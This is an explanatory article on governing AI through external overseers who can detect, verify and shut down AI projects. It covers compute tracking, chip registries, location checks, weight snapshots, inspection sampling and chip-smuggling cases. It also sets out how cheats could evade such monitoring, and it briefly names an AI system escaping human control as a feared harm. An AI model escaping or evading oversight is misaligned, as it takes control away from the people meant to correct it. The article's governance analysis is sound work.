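# Monitoring AI Projects with the Power to Shut Them Down: Feasibility and Risks

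## What it means to monitor AI projects and be able to stop them

Monitoring with the power to shut down is a form of AI governance in which a body outside the AI industry watches AI projects and can stop any it judges too dangerous. This overseer may be a national agency, a regulator under court supervision or an international organisation. Its main tool is the shutdown order, a binding instruction to stop training a model, stop running it, or close the facility where this happens. Most versions exist only as proposals, though in June 2026 a US order took two of Anthropic's Claude models offline.

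A general pause halts every project in some category, whatever anyone knows about each one, whereas an overseer stops particular projects and lets most carry on. The two overlap in practice, because a government enforcing a pause would need much the same inspectors and records. Voluntary self-regulation leaves the decision with the developer. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, recounts that after the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, sixteen companies had committed to publish policies on which capabilities they would treat as risky and what they would do on reaching them. Nobody outside those companies gained the power to stop them. A company's own off switch is a technical means of halting a model, and the company decides when to press it. An overseer might well rely on that switch to carry out an order, but would then need a way to know that the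 company had used it.

### Why overseers would watch compute

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights. To train one, a developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips in a data centre, often for months, while software adjusts the weights until the model performs well. Running the finished model to answer requests, called inference, takes far less hardware, and anyone with a copy of the weights can do it. Some developers publish their weights, and these open-weight models can run on machines that no overseer knows about. A shutdown order during training stops a model before it is finished, but once copies of the weights have spread, closing one data centre leaves all the other copies running.

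Most proposals for overseeing AI projects monitor compute, the processing power used for training and inference, because algorithms and data are easy to copy and send anywhere. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief, gives the standard reasons for choosing compute. Frontier AI needs a lot of it, and the amount used for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A supplier can withhold a chip, unlike a published idea, and an auditor can count chips and measure their speed. The supply is also concentrated, with one Taiwanese company, TSMC, making about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Belfield compares this with the nuclear trade, where each dual-use item under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

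In mid-2025, the largest AI data centres each used as much electricity as a small city because they held hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip at the time, drew about as much power as an average American home and cost around $30,000. These figures come from *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for halting the race to superhuman AI.

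The size of a training run is usually measured in FLOP, the number of individual arithmetic operations it takes. By Belfield's figures, OpenAI's GPT-2 took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP and GPT-4 about 2 × 10²⁵, ten thousand times as many. Several regulatory schemes apply extra scrutiny to runs above a set threshold, commonly 10²⁶ FLOP. Regulators care about what a model can do, but while the developer knows the size of a run beforehand, often nobody learns what the model can do until after training, or even after release.

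Compute is a proxy for danger, and it may become a less reliable one as better algorithms get more capability out of the same chips. Belfield accepts that the case for compute-based institutions would be much weaker if algorithms improved sharply or if developers learned to spread training across many sites. The online supplement argues that as algorithms improve, smaller numbers of chips become dangerous, and governments may eventually be unable to find them all. If that is right, this kind of monitoring works best early, when there is the least evidence of danger.

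### Where the idea came from

Proposals to regulate AI research are older than the present industry. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) listed regulation among the most promising medium-term responses to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above human level across a wide variety of tasks.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the broadest argument for strong monitoring in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and no ball can be put back. Real atomic bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make, but Bostrom imagines a history in which a battery, a piece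 of metal and some glass were enough. Any competent student could then have destroyed a city, and governments would have had no realistic way to confiscate the world's glass.

The hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball, meaning that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably prevent individuals or small groups from breaking the law, and no mechanism reliably solves the most serious coordination problems between states. Motives also vary widely enough that a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over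 a decade.

Bostrom thinks that changing people's motives would help only a little. The remaining options are preventive policing, which would catch almost anyone who prepared a catastrophic act, and global governance strong enough to hold states to an agreement they would rather break. Some dangers would require both. He mentions artificial intelligence only in passing, in a list of technologies that might tempt states to strike first. Domestic policing would do little against that danger because the states themselves would be the attackers.

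He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false, and he declines to say whether more surveillance and global governance would be good on balance. He warns that despots could use such powers against rebellion, and that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would show a better way. He calls a surveillance system kept on standby "turnkey totalitarianism" and, as a partial remedy, suggests designing it so that several independent parties must consent before it operates.

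Sceptics disputed Bostrom's premises as well as his remedy. The economist Robin Hanson replied to a pre-publication version of the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*. Hanson (2018) doubted that technology was making the world steadily more vulnerable and warned against relying too heavily on governance. *On the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* objects that not many people want to cause a global catastrophe. That is true but weakens Bostrom's argument only slightly, since it requires very few such people, perhaps one in a million.

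Bostrom's discussion of the surveillance state matters less for AI than his concession that restricting materials and equipment works well against some threats and fails only where the ingredients are widely available. One of his examples is DNA synthesis, which a few closely monitored providers could offer as a service instead of selling the machines to anyone who asks. Compute monitoring would apply the same approach to AI by watching large data centres. This would be far less intrusive than watching everybody, and it would work for as long as dangerous AI needs rare hardware.

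In 2023, after an open letter called for a six-month pause on the largest AI training runs, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, argued in TIME magazine for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium with no exception for governments or militaries. *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (Yudkowsky, 2023) proposes that states shut down all large clusters of AI chips, track every such chip sold, and cap training compute, lowering the cap over the years as algorithms improve. Yudkowsky wrote that states should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike" in a country outside the agreement, even at some risk of nuclear war. Nobody would assess projects one by one under this ban, but enforcing it would require the same ability to find chips and stop their use.

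In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one reader argued that any serious arms treaty implies force as a last resort, after diplomacy and sanctions. Another replied that the plan makes sense if catastrophe is more than 99% likely without it, but is "absolutely insane" if the figure is below 20%. Better monitoring technology would not settle this disagreement, because it depends on a probability that nobody knows how to measure.

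Around the same time, the idea of an international agency took hold, usually by analogy with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), three of the company's leaders proposed an authority that could inspect any effort above a certain threshold, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could adopt such measures voluntarily at first, and individual countries could follow. But they argued against trying to stop superintelligence altogether, which "would require something like a global surveillance regime" and might fail even then.

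Other proposals would let only one developer train the largest models. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) proposed an international institution with the sole right to train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would require cloud-computing companies to block all other large runs. *Taking control* (2023) combined the same consortium with a global cap on compute and presented the plan as a form of democratic oversight. This arrangement simplifies monitoring because any large run outside the consortium would be illegal, but it does not settle who would stop the consortium itself.

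Belfield describes a more gradual route, in which national regulators come first and an international agency later harmonises and monitors their work. Training runs that broke the rules would have to halt. This agency would assess individual companies and data centres, while a rival design would certify whole countries and leave them to regulate their own companies. Critics of the IAEA analogy object that AI is intangible software and that states do not agree about its dangers as they did about nuclear energy in 1957. Belfield answers the software objection well by pointing out that training takes place in enormous buildings full of expensive equipment. The answer on agreement is weaker, because many governments accept that advanced AI could threaten national security, but accepting a foreign inspector who can close a data centre is a much bigger step. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan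 to change the ending* describes a 2026 plan from Daniel Kokotajlo that has no single global regulator. Each country would police its own companies while the others verify.

### The chain of steps and the time it takes

Stopping a dangerous AI project takes the same five steps whatever form the overseer takes. The overseer must detect that the project exists, then verify what it is doing without relying on the developer's word. Somebody must judge whether the activity is dangerous enough to stop, and somebody with legal authority must issue the order. Then people or machines must carry out the order and make sure the work does not resume elsewhere. Because every step must succeed, the whole process is less reliable than any single step. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the process would work only 59% of the time (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

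It also has to be fast enough. Writing *t* for the time each step takes, the test is:

*t*(detect) + *t*(verify) + *t*(judge) + *t*(order) + *t*(execute) < *T*

*T* is the time from the start of the dangerous activity to the last moment when stopping it would still prevent the harm. That moment can come well before anyone is hurt. For example, if the danger is that someone steals a model's weights, *T* ends when the thief has a copy.

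In a hypothetical case with invented figures, a developer starts an undeclared training run that will finish in 90 days and plans to publish the weights immediately afterward. The overseer needs 30 days to notice the unusual power use, 21 to determine what the chips are doing, 14 to assess the danger, 10 to obtain an order and 2 to carry it out. The total is 77 days, so the overseer stops the run 13 days before it finishes. If the developer can appeal and the order is suspended for 21 days during the appeal, the total rises to 98 days, and the weights are already public by then.

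If the model were already finished and running, and could copy itself to outside servers within three days, the same overseer would act too late. Even if it noticed the problem instantly, the other four steps would take 47 days. To meet the deadline, it would need sensors already in place, criteria for danger agreed beforehand, and an official with standing authority to act. With 6 hours for detection, 12 for verification, 24 for judgement, 6 for the order and 2 for execution, it would finish in 50 of the 72 hours, but would have only one day to discover whether the alarm was false.

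Bostrom argues that the warning before a catastrophe could be as short as hours or days, while surveillance systems and international agreements take years to build. The capacity to intervene would therefore have to exist before anyone could show that it was needed.

Supporters want a standing mechanism to monitor and stop AI projects largely because they fear irreversible harms, such as an AI system escaping human control, and do not trust companies racing each other to stop in time. Opponents fear that officials could use the mechanism to shut down a rival's or a critic's technology on evidence the public cannot check. Some also fear that the leading companies would shape the rules to keep out competitors, or that an attempt to enforce the rules abroad would start a war.

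## Finding AI chips and data centres

An overseer can inspect or close only the facilities it knows about. It can search for the buildings, which use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat, or it can follow the chips from the factory to whoever ends up with them. Both approaches work much better for large projects than for small ones.

### How large a hidden project would be

At full speed, an AI chip such as the H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second. During training, chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so a developer may get only 40% of that speed. A cluster of 100,000 chips would then do 4 × 10¹⁹ useful operations per second. It would finish a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the common regulatory threshold, in about 29 days. With 1,000 chips, the same run would take about eight years.

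An H100 draws about 0.7 kilowatts, or roughly twice that including its share of the server, network and cooling. On that basis, the clusters compare with ordinary electricity users roughly as follows.

| Chips | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP | Power | Similar load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29 days | 140 MW | A large electric steelworks |
| 10,000 | 9½ months | 14 MW | A car assembly plant |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1.4 MW | A hospital or small factory |

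Even a large country has few sites that draw 140 megawatts, and its grid operators know them, but sites that draw 1.4 megawatts are common. Both clusters use about 97 gigawatt-hours of electricity in total, but the small one spreads this over eight years. A developer could therefore avoid detection by training slowly, but competitors would have overtaken its model long before it was finished. Newer chips do more computation per watt, so the power needed for the same training run falls with each generation.

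If the overseer notices a site only when its power use jumps, a 29-day run may be over before anyone has worked out what the building is. Construction takes much longer, so it is a better time to look.

### Searching for the buildings

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists ten ways to catch a country that breaks an AI treaty. Five need no permission from the suspected country: satellite and aerial imaging, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and whistleblowers. Three require it to admit inspectors to data centres, chip factories or the premises of AI developers. The other two depend on rules requiring companies to build chips that report either their location or a forbidden use. The list is based on a literature review and informal interviews with experts, and Wasil and colleagues call it an initial step. They suggest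 testing the methods through exercises in which one team tries to hide a project and another tries to find it.

Commercial satellites can photograph details less than a metre across, enough to pick out cooling units and deliveries of equipment. Data centres are harder to hide from infrared cameras, because almost all the electricity they use leaves as heat. The IAEA already uses satellite images to check what countries declare about their nuclear activities and to plan inspections. But an image cannot show what the computers inside are doing, and a large, hot building may hold ordinary web servers. A country that expected satellite monitoring could build underground, disguise the site as another kind of plant that uses a lot of energy, or release the heat into a large body of water.

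Anyone with a site's electricity records can estimate the most computing it could have done by running the calculation above in reverse. A foreign overseer would need either a source inside the grid company or permission to install meters, whereas a national regulator could order utilities to report large new connections. Wasil and colleagues warn that such estimates may be precise enough to detect only large violations. Economists have used the same method, comparing China's electricity consumption with its reported growth to argue that the growth figures were too high. The method works badly where a data centre sits inside a power station and outsiders cannot measure how much electricity it takes.

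Customs records could show that a country is importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need, and banks could flag unusually large purchases. At $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion, which is hard to hide. Exporting countries already hold much of this information, so the importing country's agreement is not required. The US State Department already does similar checks on buyers of American arms through its Blue Lantern programme, before it issues a licence and again before and after shipment. The records would miss chips that a country makes itself or has owned for years, and a buyer can hide the size of its purchases by spreading them across shell companies.

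None of these methods shows what a building is for, but spies and insiders can sometimes find out. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) graded 35 measures by technical readiness and gave the top grade to espionage, protected channels for whistleblowers and tracking leading researchers. The grade means only that no technical obstacle stands in the way, and doesn't cover whether a government should track scientists. The three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to halt the most dangerous AI development, and they describe their grades as preliminary.

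A whistleblower might be an engineer, a contractor or a neighbour who notices a new substation. Wasil and colleagues propose encouraging whistleblowers with anonymous reporting channels, legal support, job protection and money. Their model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties that result from a tip. In 2016, three people who reported Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds shared $83 million after the bank settled for $415 million. Someone who exposed a secret military project could expect prison rather than the legal protection those informants had. A government could also stop its staff from contacting outsiders. Regular face-to-face interviews with employees would partly solve that problem, but only if the government let the interviewers in.

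Wasil and colleagues accept that every method has weaknesses and hope that, in combination, one will detect what another misses. But the methods' misses are unlikely to be independent, because a state can weaken three methods at once by burying a data centre, giving it a dedicated power supply and filling it with domestic chips. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that three methods each miss 30% of hidden sites. Together they would miss only 2.7% (0.3³) if the misses were independent, but the real figure could be much closer to 30%. The combination should work better against a company, which has to buy its chips and electricity from somebody else.

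### Following the chips

MIRI's *Summary* of a longer technical report recommends tracking chips rather than data centres, because many data centres never train AI and the chip supply chain is easier to secure. The few factories that can make advanced chips depend on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Inspectors could estimate the maximum number of chips a factory can produce by counting those machines or even measuring the floor space. Barnett and colleagues rate detecting new factories as ready now and inspecting existing ones as needing significant work.

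Once the overseer knows how many chips exist, it could track them with a registry that records each chip's serial number, owner, location and every later sale. The main concern would be chips that left the factory but are missing from the registry. American law already requires companies to be able to trace certain prescription drugs in a similar way, package by package. Barnett and colleagues see no technical hurdle to tracking chip shipments through manufacturers and distributors, and they urge governments to begin soon because every year of untracked sales makes the job harder.

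Someone also has to check that the chips are where the registry lists them. Inspectors could do this by visiting data centres, comparing serial numbers with the records and looking for signs of tampering. The New START nuclear treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year for tasks such as counting warheads. Nuclear inspectors also use numbered seals that show whether anyone has moved the material. MIRI thinks such inspections could start almost immediately if the country concerned agrees.

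A registry would list the owners of chips, who are often not the ones using them. Cloud companies rent out chips by the hour, so a developer can do a large training run without buying any. Customer checks would fill this gap by having cloud companies verify the identity of each large customer, as banks do, and report anyone who rents more than a set amount. This requires little new technology, since the companies already measure usage for billing. The checks would not cover developers with their own data centres, and a customer could evade them by splitting an order among several providers or using a front company.

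Location verification would use the chip itself to show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the server sending its message must be within 1,500 kilometres. Shanghai is more than 3,500 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there could not answer a Singapore server in that time, and a cheat could only add to the delay. The weakness is that someone could extract the key and use another device to answer in the chip's place. MIRI warns that current chips could not withstand a well-resourced attacker who tried this.

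Sources disagree about how ready the technology is. Barnett and colleagues gave location tracking inside chips their lowest grade, reserved for ideas without a working prototype. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Nvidia's engineers may disagree. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), a Newsroom America article relaying an MIT Technology Review interview, quotes Representative Bill Foster recalling their reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Foster co-sponsors the bill in question. Both sides could be right, because a rough location check that stops an ordinary smuggler is much easier to build than one that holds up against a government with a laboratory.

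### Where US chip-tracking law stands

Foster's bill is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025. It would require a way to check where exported AI chips are, through site inspections, statements by companies or location pings. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement and lets the department choose the method. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that the inspections in the bill are only "periodic". An owner who knows the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive, so inspections should be random or come at very short notice.

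On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican published the text of the annual defence bill, which contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The Chip Security Act is one of three export-control measures in the bill, and Congress was on track to pass them within days, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), which relays Bloomberg. The House had not yet voted when the text came out, so chip tracking was still a proposal. The bill would also direct the Commerce Department to require licences for remote access to AI chips, which would extend export controls from the sale of chips to their rental.

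This would only partly help an overseer of AI projects. The committee's version is meant to stop smuggling to China, so it covers chips exported to, or transferred within, foreign countries. It would not help the government find chips that stay in the United States.

### Chips already lost from view

The same day, the US government announced new charges in its largest chip-smuggling case. The Department of Justice alleges in *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) that three people conspired to send servers containing Nvidia chips to China for customers that included Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore. One defendant allegedly used his own companies to conceal who was really ordering the servers. Another co-founded the server maker Super Micro (Oreskovic, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving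 Megaspeed*, 2026). The co-founder is awaiting trial and the other two are fugitives, so no court has yet tested the allegations.

AFP's *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that smugglers allegedly set up replica servers to satisfy American inspectors after the real ones had gone to China. If that is true, inspectors who visited and counted the machines would have found nothing wrong. To detect the swap, they would have needed to check each chip's identity, using its serial number and a signed reply from the chip.

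Viviani (2026), in *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*, values the case at $2.5 billion. If each chip cost $50,000, including its share of the server, that would buy 50,000 chips. A single developer with all of these chips and the data centre capacity to run them could have completed a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about two months. Nothing in the charges suggests that one developer received them all, and chips scattered among many buyers are much less useful for training.

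Other cases are smaller. In October 2026 federal agents arrested the owner of a Californian technology company accused of smuggling servers to China, according to the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). In August, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers. At the usual eight chips per server, that is about 1,000 chips, as many as the smallest cluster in the table. The prosecutors called a senior Nvidia manager the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. A registry that relies on manufacturers and distributors to enter the data would depend on people in such positions.

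Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee in December that diversion was hard to control because it probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer". US officials have reportedly also pointed to gaps in Nvidia's own checks (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*). Tracking chips that far would require a record of every resale. Prosecutions cover only the schemes that investigators discovered, so they cannot be used to determine how many chips are missing.

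New rules would not help an overseer find these chips. Wasil and colleagues suggest fitting old chips with tracking devices or phasing them out, but the overseer would have to find the chips before doing either. Its best hope is to detect the power supply and cooling system that a large number of them in one place would still need. Old chips wear out and become obsolete, which would gradually solve the problem if the amount of computing needed for a dangerous model stayed the same.

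### Why projects become easier to hide

That amount is falling as algorithms and training data improve. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes the usual measure of this, "effective compute", which is a developer's actual training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take a tenth as much in about two years (ln 10 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 2.1) and a hundredth in a little over four. The cluster with the power demand of a hospital could then train it in 29 days.

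Tripling is an assumption, and measurements vary. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a tenfold gain would take over three and a half years. But these runs used at most 10¹⁹ FLOP, ten million times less than the regulatory threshold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many innovations do little at small scale and much more at large scale. Progress at the frontier has therefore probably been faster. Scale dependence also helps the overseer a little, because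 methods that work well only in huge runs are less useful to somebody with a small hidden cluster.

Sudden jumps are possible too. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) reports that a standard program for solving optimisation problems became more than 1,000 times faster between 1988 and 1995. In AI, the most striking recent figures come from OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Pachocki (2026) published the record in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed it in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Log-perplexity, the form of loss they used, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after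 that, seven times as fast.

For detection, it matters how much of the change came from efficiency and how much from bigger training runs, which remain visible. The curve alone does not separate the two. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that two years of ordinary research happened to produce results just as OpenAI solved its scaling problems and put its spare computing capacity to use. If so, the steep part of the curve may not last. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR staff member who thinks that compute efficiency accounts for a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches a model to solve problems and write code.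 Efficiency gains at that stage would not appear in the curve. An overseer would be unwise to count on four years of warning, or even two.

A monitor could lower its threshold as efficiency improves, but it would then have to watch many more sites, most of them harmless. Developers can also spread a run over several locations, and MIRI expects that watching only the largest data centres would encourage cheats to do this. A hundred sites with 1,000 chips each would draw 1.4 megawatts apiece, too little to stand out to satellite analysts. But the chips in a large training run have to exchange enormous amounts of data, so distance slows the work down, and the traffic between sites can help reveal the run. Splitting up a run defeats methods for finding large buildings, but it is much less effective against a registry of every chip, because the project would still need 100,000 of them.

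Inference is the hardest to detect because it needs so little hardware. One server with eight chips, drawing about 11 kilowatts, can run many large open-weight models. Wasil and colleagues leave detecting forbidden inference to future research. An operation that ran many thousands of copies at once, for example to automate AI research, would need a large data centre and would be about as easy to find as a training run. To find an operation running only a few copies, the overseer would have to monitor small businesses and eventually home computers, a measure that Barnett and colleagues place in their lowest category of readiness.

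## Verifying what the chips are being used for

From the outside, a data center looks much the same whether its chips are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions, so an overseer that has found the building still has to find out what the chips are doing. It cannot simply demand a copy of everything, because the weights, training data and code are the developer's most valuable secrets, and a government would fear losing them to a rival. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the developer declare what its chips are doing, and then to test the declaration while learning almost nothing else.

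### Weight snapshots and training records

Several later proposals build on Yonadav Shavit's *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), named after a large language model of the time. A model of that size does not fit on one chip, so developers split its weights into pieces called shards, and each chip updates its own shard after every training step. Under Shavit's scheme, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls the hardware) would briefly freeze the chip at random moments and copy its shard to the developer's own storage. The timing must be random because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each copy.

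The firmware would also compute a hash of the shard, and the overseer would receive only the hash. A hash is a short number that anyone with the shard can compute again, but nobody can reconstruct the shard from it or find other data that gives the same number.

A hash doesn't show how the model was made, so the developer must also keep a training transcript. This contains the settings of the run, the training data in the order it was used, and full copies of the weights saved at intervals. Repeating the training steps from one saved copy should produce the next, apart from small differences caused by hardware noise. The overseer reruns only a few randomly chosen stretches. If the transcript is genuine and leads to the shard that the chip logged, the overseer can use it to determine how much compute the run used, what data went into it and whether the result breaks a rule.

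The overseer doesn't have to read any of this. The developer first hands over hashes of the transcript, which commit the developer to one version. Later it loads the real files into a small, offline "trusted cluster" that both sides have checked. The cluster reruns the chosen stretches, tests for compliance and reports only whether the developer passed.

Inspectors would visit a random sample of chips, or have them sent to a neutral site if the developer does not want outsiders in its data centre. They would check serial numbers and look for tampering, as in any chip inspection, and also collect the logged hashes. Shavit accepts that someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, and counts on the damage being visible afterwards.

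The weak point is proving that a transcript is genuine. Shavit borrows from "proof of learning", a technique for settling who owns a model, but other researchers have found ways to forge such proofs. A developer hiding a forbidden run is better equipped to forge one than a model thief, because it has the true transcript to work from and may be willing to pay twice the cost of training to produce a false one. One remedy is to make the developer commit to its settings and data before training starts, when it cannot know which shard the firmware will capture. But in reinforcement learning the model generates much of its training data as it goes, so the developer cannot commit to that data in advance. This gap matters more now than it did in 2023, because reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training.

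AI chips can also do climate modelling and other scientific work, which the firmware cannot reliably distinguish from training. Until someone solves this problem, Shavit would exempt some chips, and the guarantee would apply only to the chips that the developer lets the overseer monitor.

### How many checks are enough

An overseer does not have to check everything. Suppose a share *f* of the records (or chips) contains evidence of a violation, and the overseer checks *n* of them, chosen independently at random. Each check misses with probability 1 − *f*, so all of them miss with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one hit is:

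*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With *f* = 1% and *n* = 300, the chance of missing every time is 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049, so the overseer finds the violation about 95% of the time. The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so 300 checks work as well on a billion records as on a hundred thousand.

| Share of records in violation | Checks needed for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
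| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Shavit applies the same reasoning to chips. A run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread over a year, would occupy about 4,000 H100s at full speed, or 4% of the chips of a developer that owns 100,000. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of the chips used in the run would have logged one in the past month, so about 3.8% of the developer's chips would hold recent evidence of the run. Inspecting 60 chips over the year would then give a 90% chance of finding at least one that holds such evidence.

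Inspecting chips worldwide would take more people, but not an enormous number. Shavit estimates that 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere among 10 million chips. That is fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. However, smaller runs require more inspections, about fifty times as many for a run one-fiftieth the size in Shavit's figures.

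A developer trying to cheat would attack the assumptions behind the formula. The formula assumes that every chip could be selected for inspection, which is false of smuggled and exempted chips. It also assumes that the developer cannot predict which chips will be selected, and this would not hold if the inspection schedule leaked. Finally, it assumes that the checks are independent. If inspectors test 300 chips in one building while the forbidden run is in another, they have in effect made only one check.

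The formula also assumes that a check always detects a violation when one is present. If it does so only with probability *d*, *f* becomes *f* × *d*. With *f* at 1% and 300 checks, a test that detects half of all violations lowers the overseer's chance of detecting a violation from 95% to 78%, and a test that detects one in ten lowers it to 26%. No number of checks can detect a perfect forgery, so the unsolved problem of forged transcripts matters far more than the number of inspectors.

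Finally, the developer chooses *f* and could spread a run over several companies so that each company's share looks tiny. Shavit proposes treating all the world's chips as one pool, but this works only for very large runs.

The same arithmetic applies to false alarms. If a test wrongly flags 1% of honest records, an overseer that makes 300 checks on an entirely honest developer has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. A single flag therefore cannot justify a shutdown order unless the test almost never flags honest records.

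### Six layers of verification

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, describes six layers of verification. Each layer is a set of methods that could, if fully developed, verify compliance without the other five. To do that, a layer has to establish that the declared work really ran, that it obeyed the rules, that known data centres ran nothing else, and that there are no hidden data centres. A cheat will exploit whichever of these four the overseer checks worst, so checking the other three well provides little assurance.

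The on-chip layer relies on security features inside the AI chips. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. Confidential computing lets several parties run an agreed program on encrypted data without showing the data to each other. A chip with both features could sign a certificate recording which model ran on which data. This would give the clearest view of any layer, and parts of it exist. The UK AI Security Institute has used confidential computing in a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined to run private safety tests. But the security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high certification. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a flaw in finished hardware, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion.

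Network taps are separate devices that copy a random sample of the data passing between chips or servers. Trusted computers then compare the sample with what the declared work should have produced. Engineers could fit some taps to existing data centres, but a tap that captured all the traffic between chips would require changes to proprietary hardware right beside the chips. The trusted computers could not check encrypted traffic without the keys. Nobody yet has a complete method for using such data to show that a cluster ran only what its owner declared.

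Analogue sensors measure physical effects such as power draw, temperature and electromagnetic emissions. They work alongside trusted chips that rerun samples of the declared work, much as in Shavit's scheme. If the reruns match but the data centre used more electricity or time than the declared work needs, it was probably running undeclared work too. Sensors cannot be exact, so small amounts of hidden work would go undetected, and a precise system might need a sensor for every chip.

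Whistleblower programmes are much closer to being ready. Wasil and colleagues focus on protecting and paying informants, and Baker and colleagues add that employees should be able to read, in confidence, what their employer has declared. Everyone who had done the actual work would then recognise a false declaration. Large projects involve many such people. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254. However, a government could restrict a secret project to a small, closely watched team, and fewer people will be needed as AI takes over more of the engineering.

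Interviews are meant to catch staff who do not intend to reveal anything. A large group would find it hard to tell the same false story under questioning, but nobody knows how often trained liars would succeed. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues decline to recommend developing them because governments could easily misuse them.

National intelligence agencies can use spies, intercepted messages and hacking, all without the suspect's cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies rather than through its own work. But a country can rarely show others how it knows, and most countries have no intelligence agencies comparable to the American or Chinese ones.

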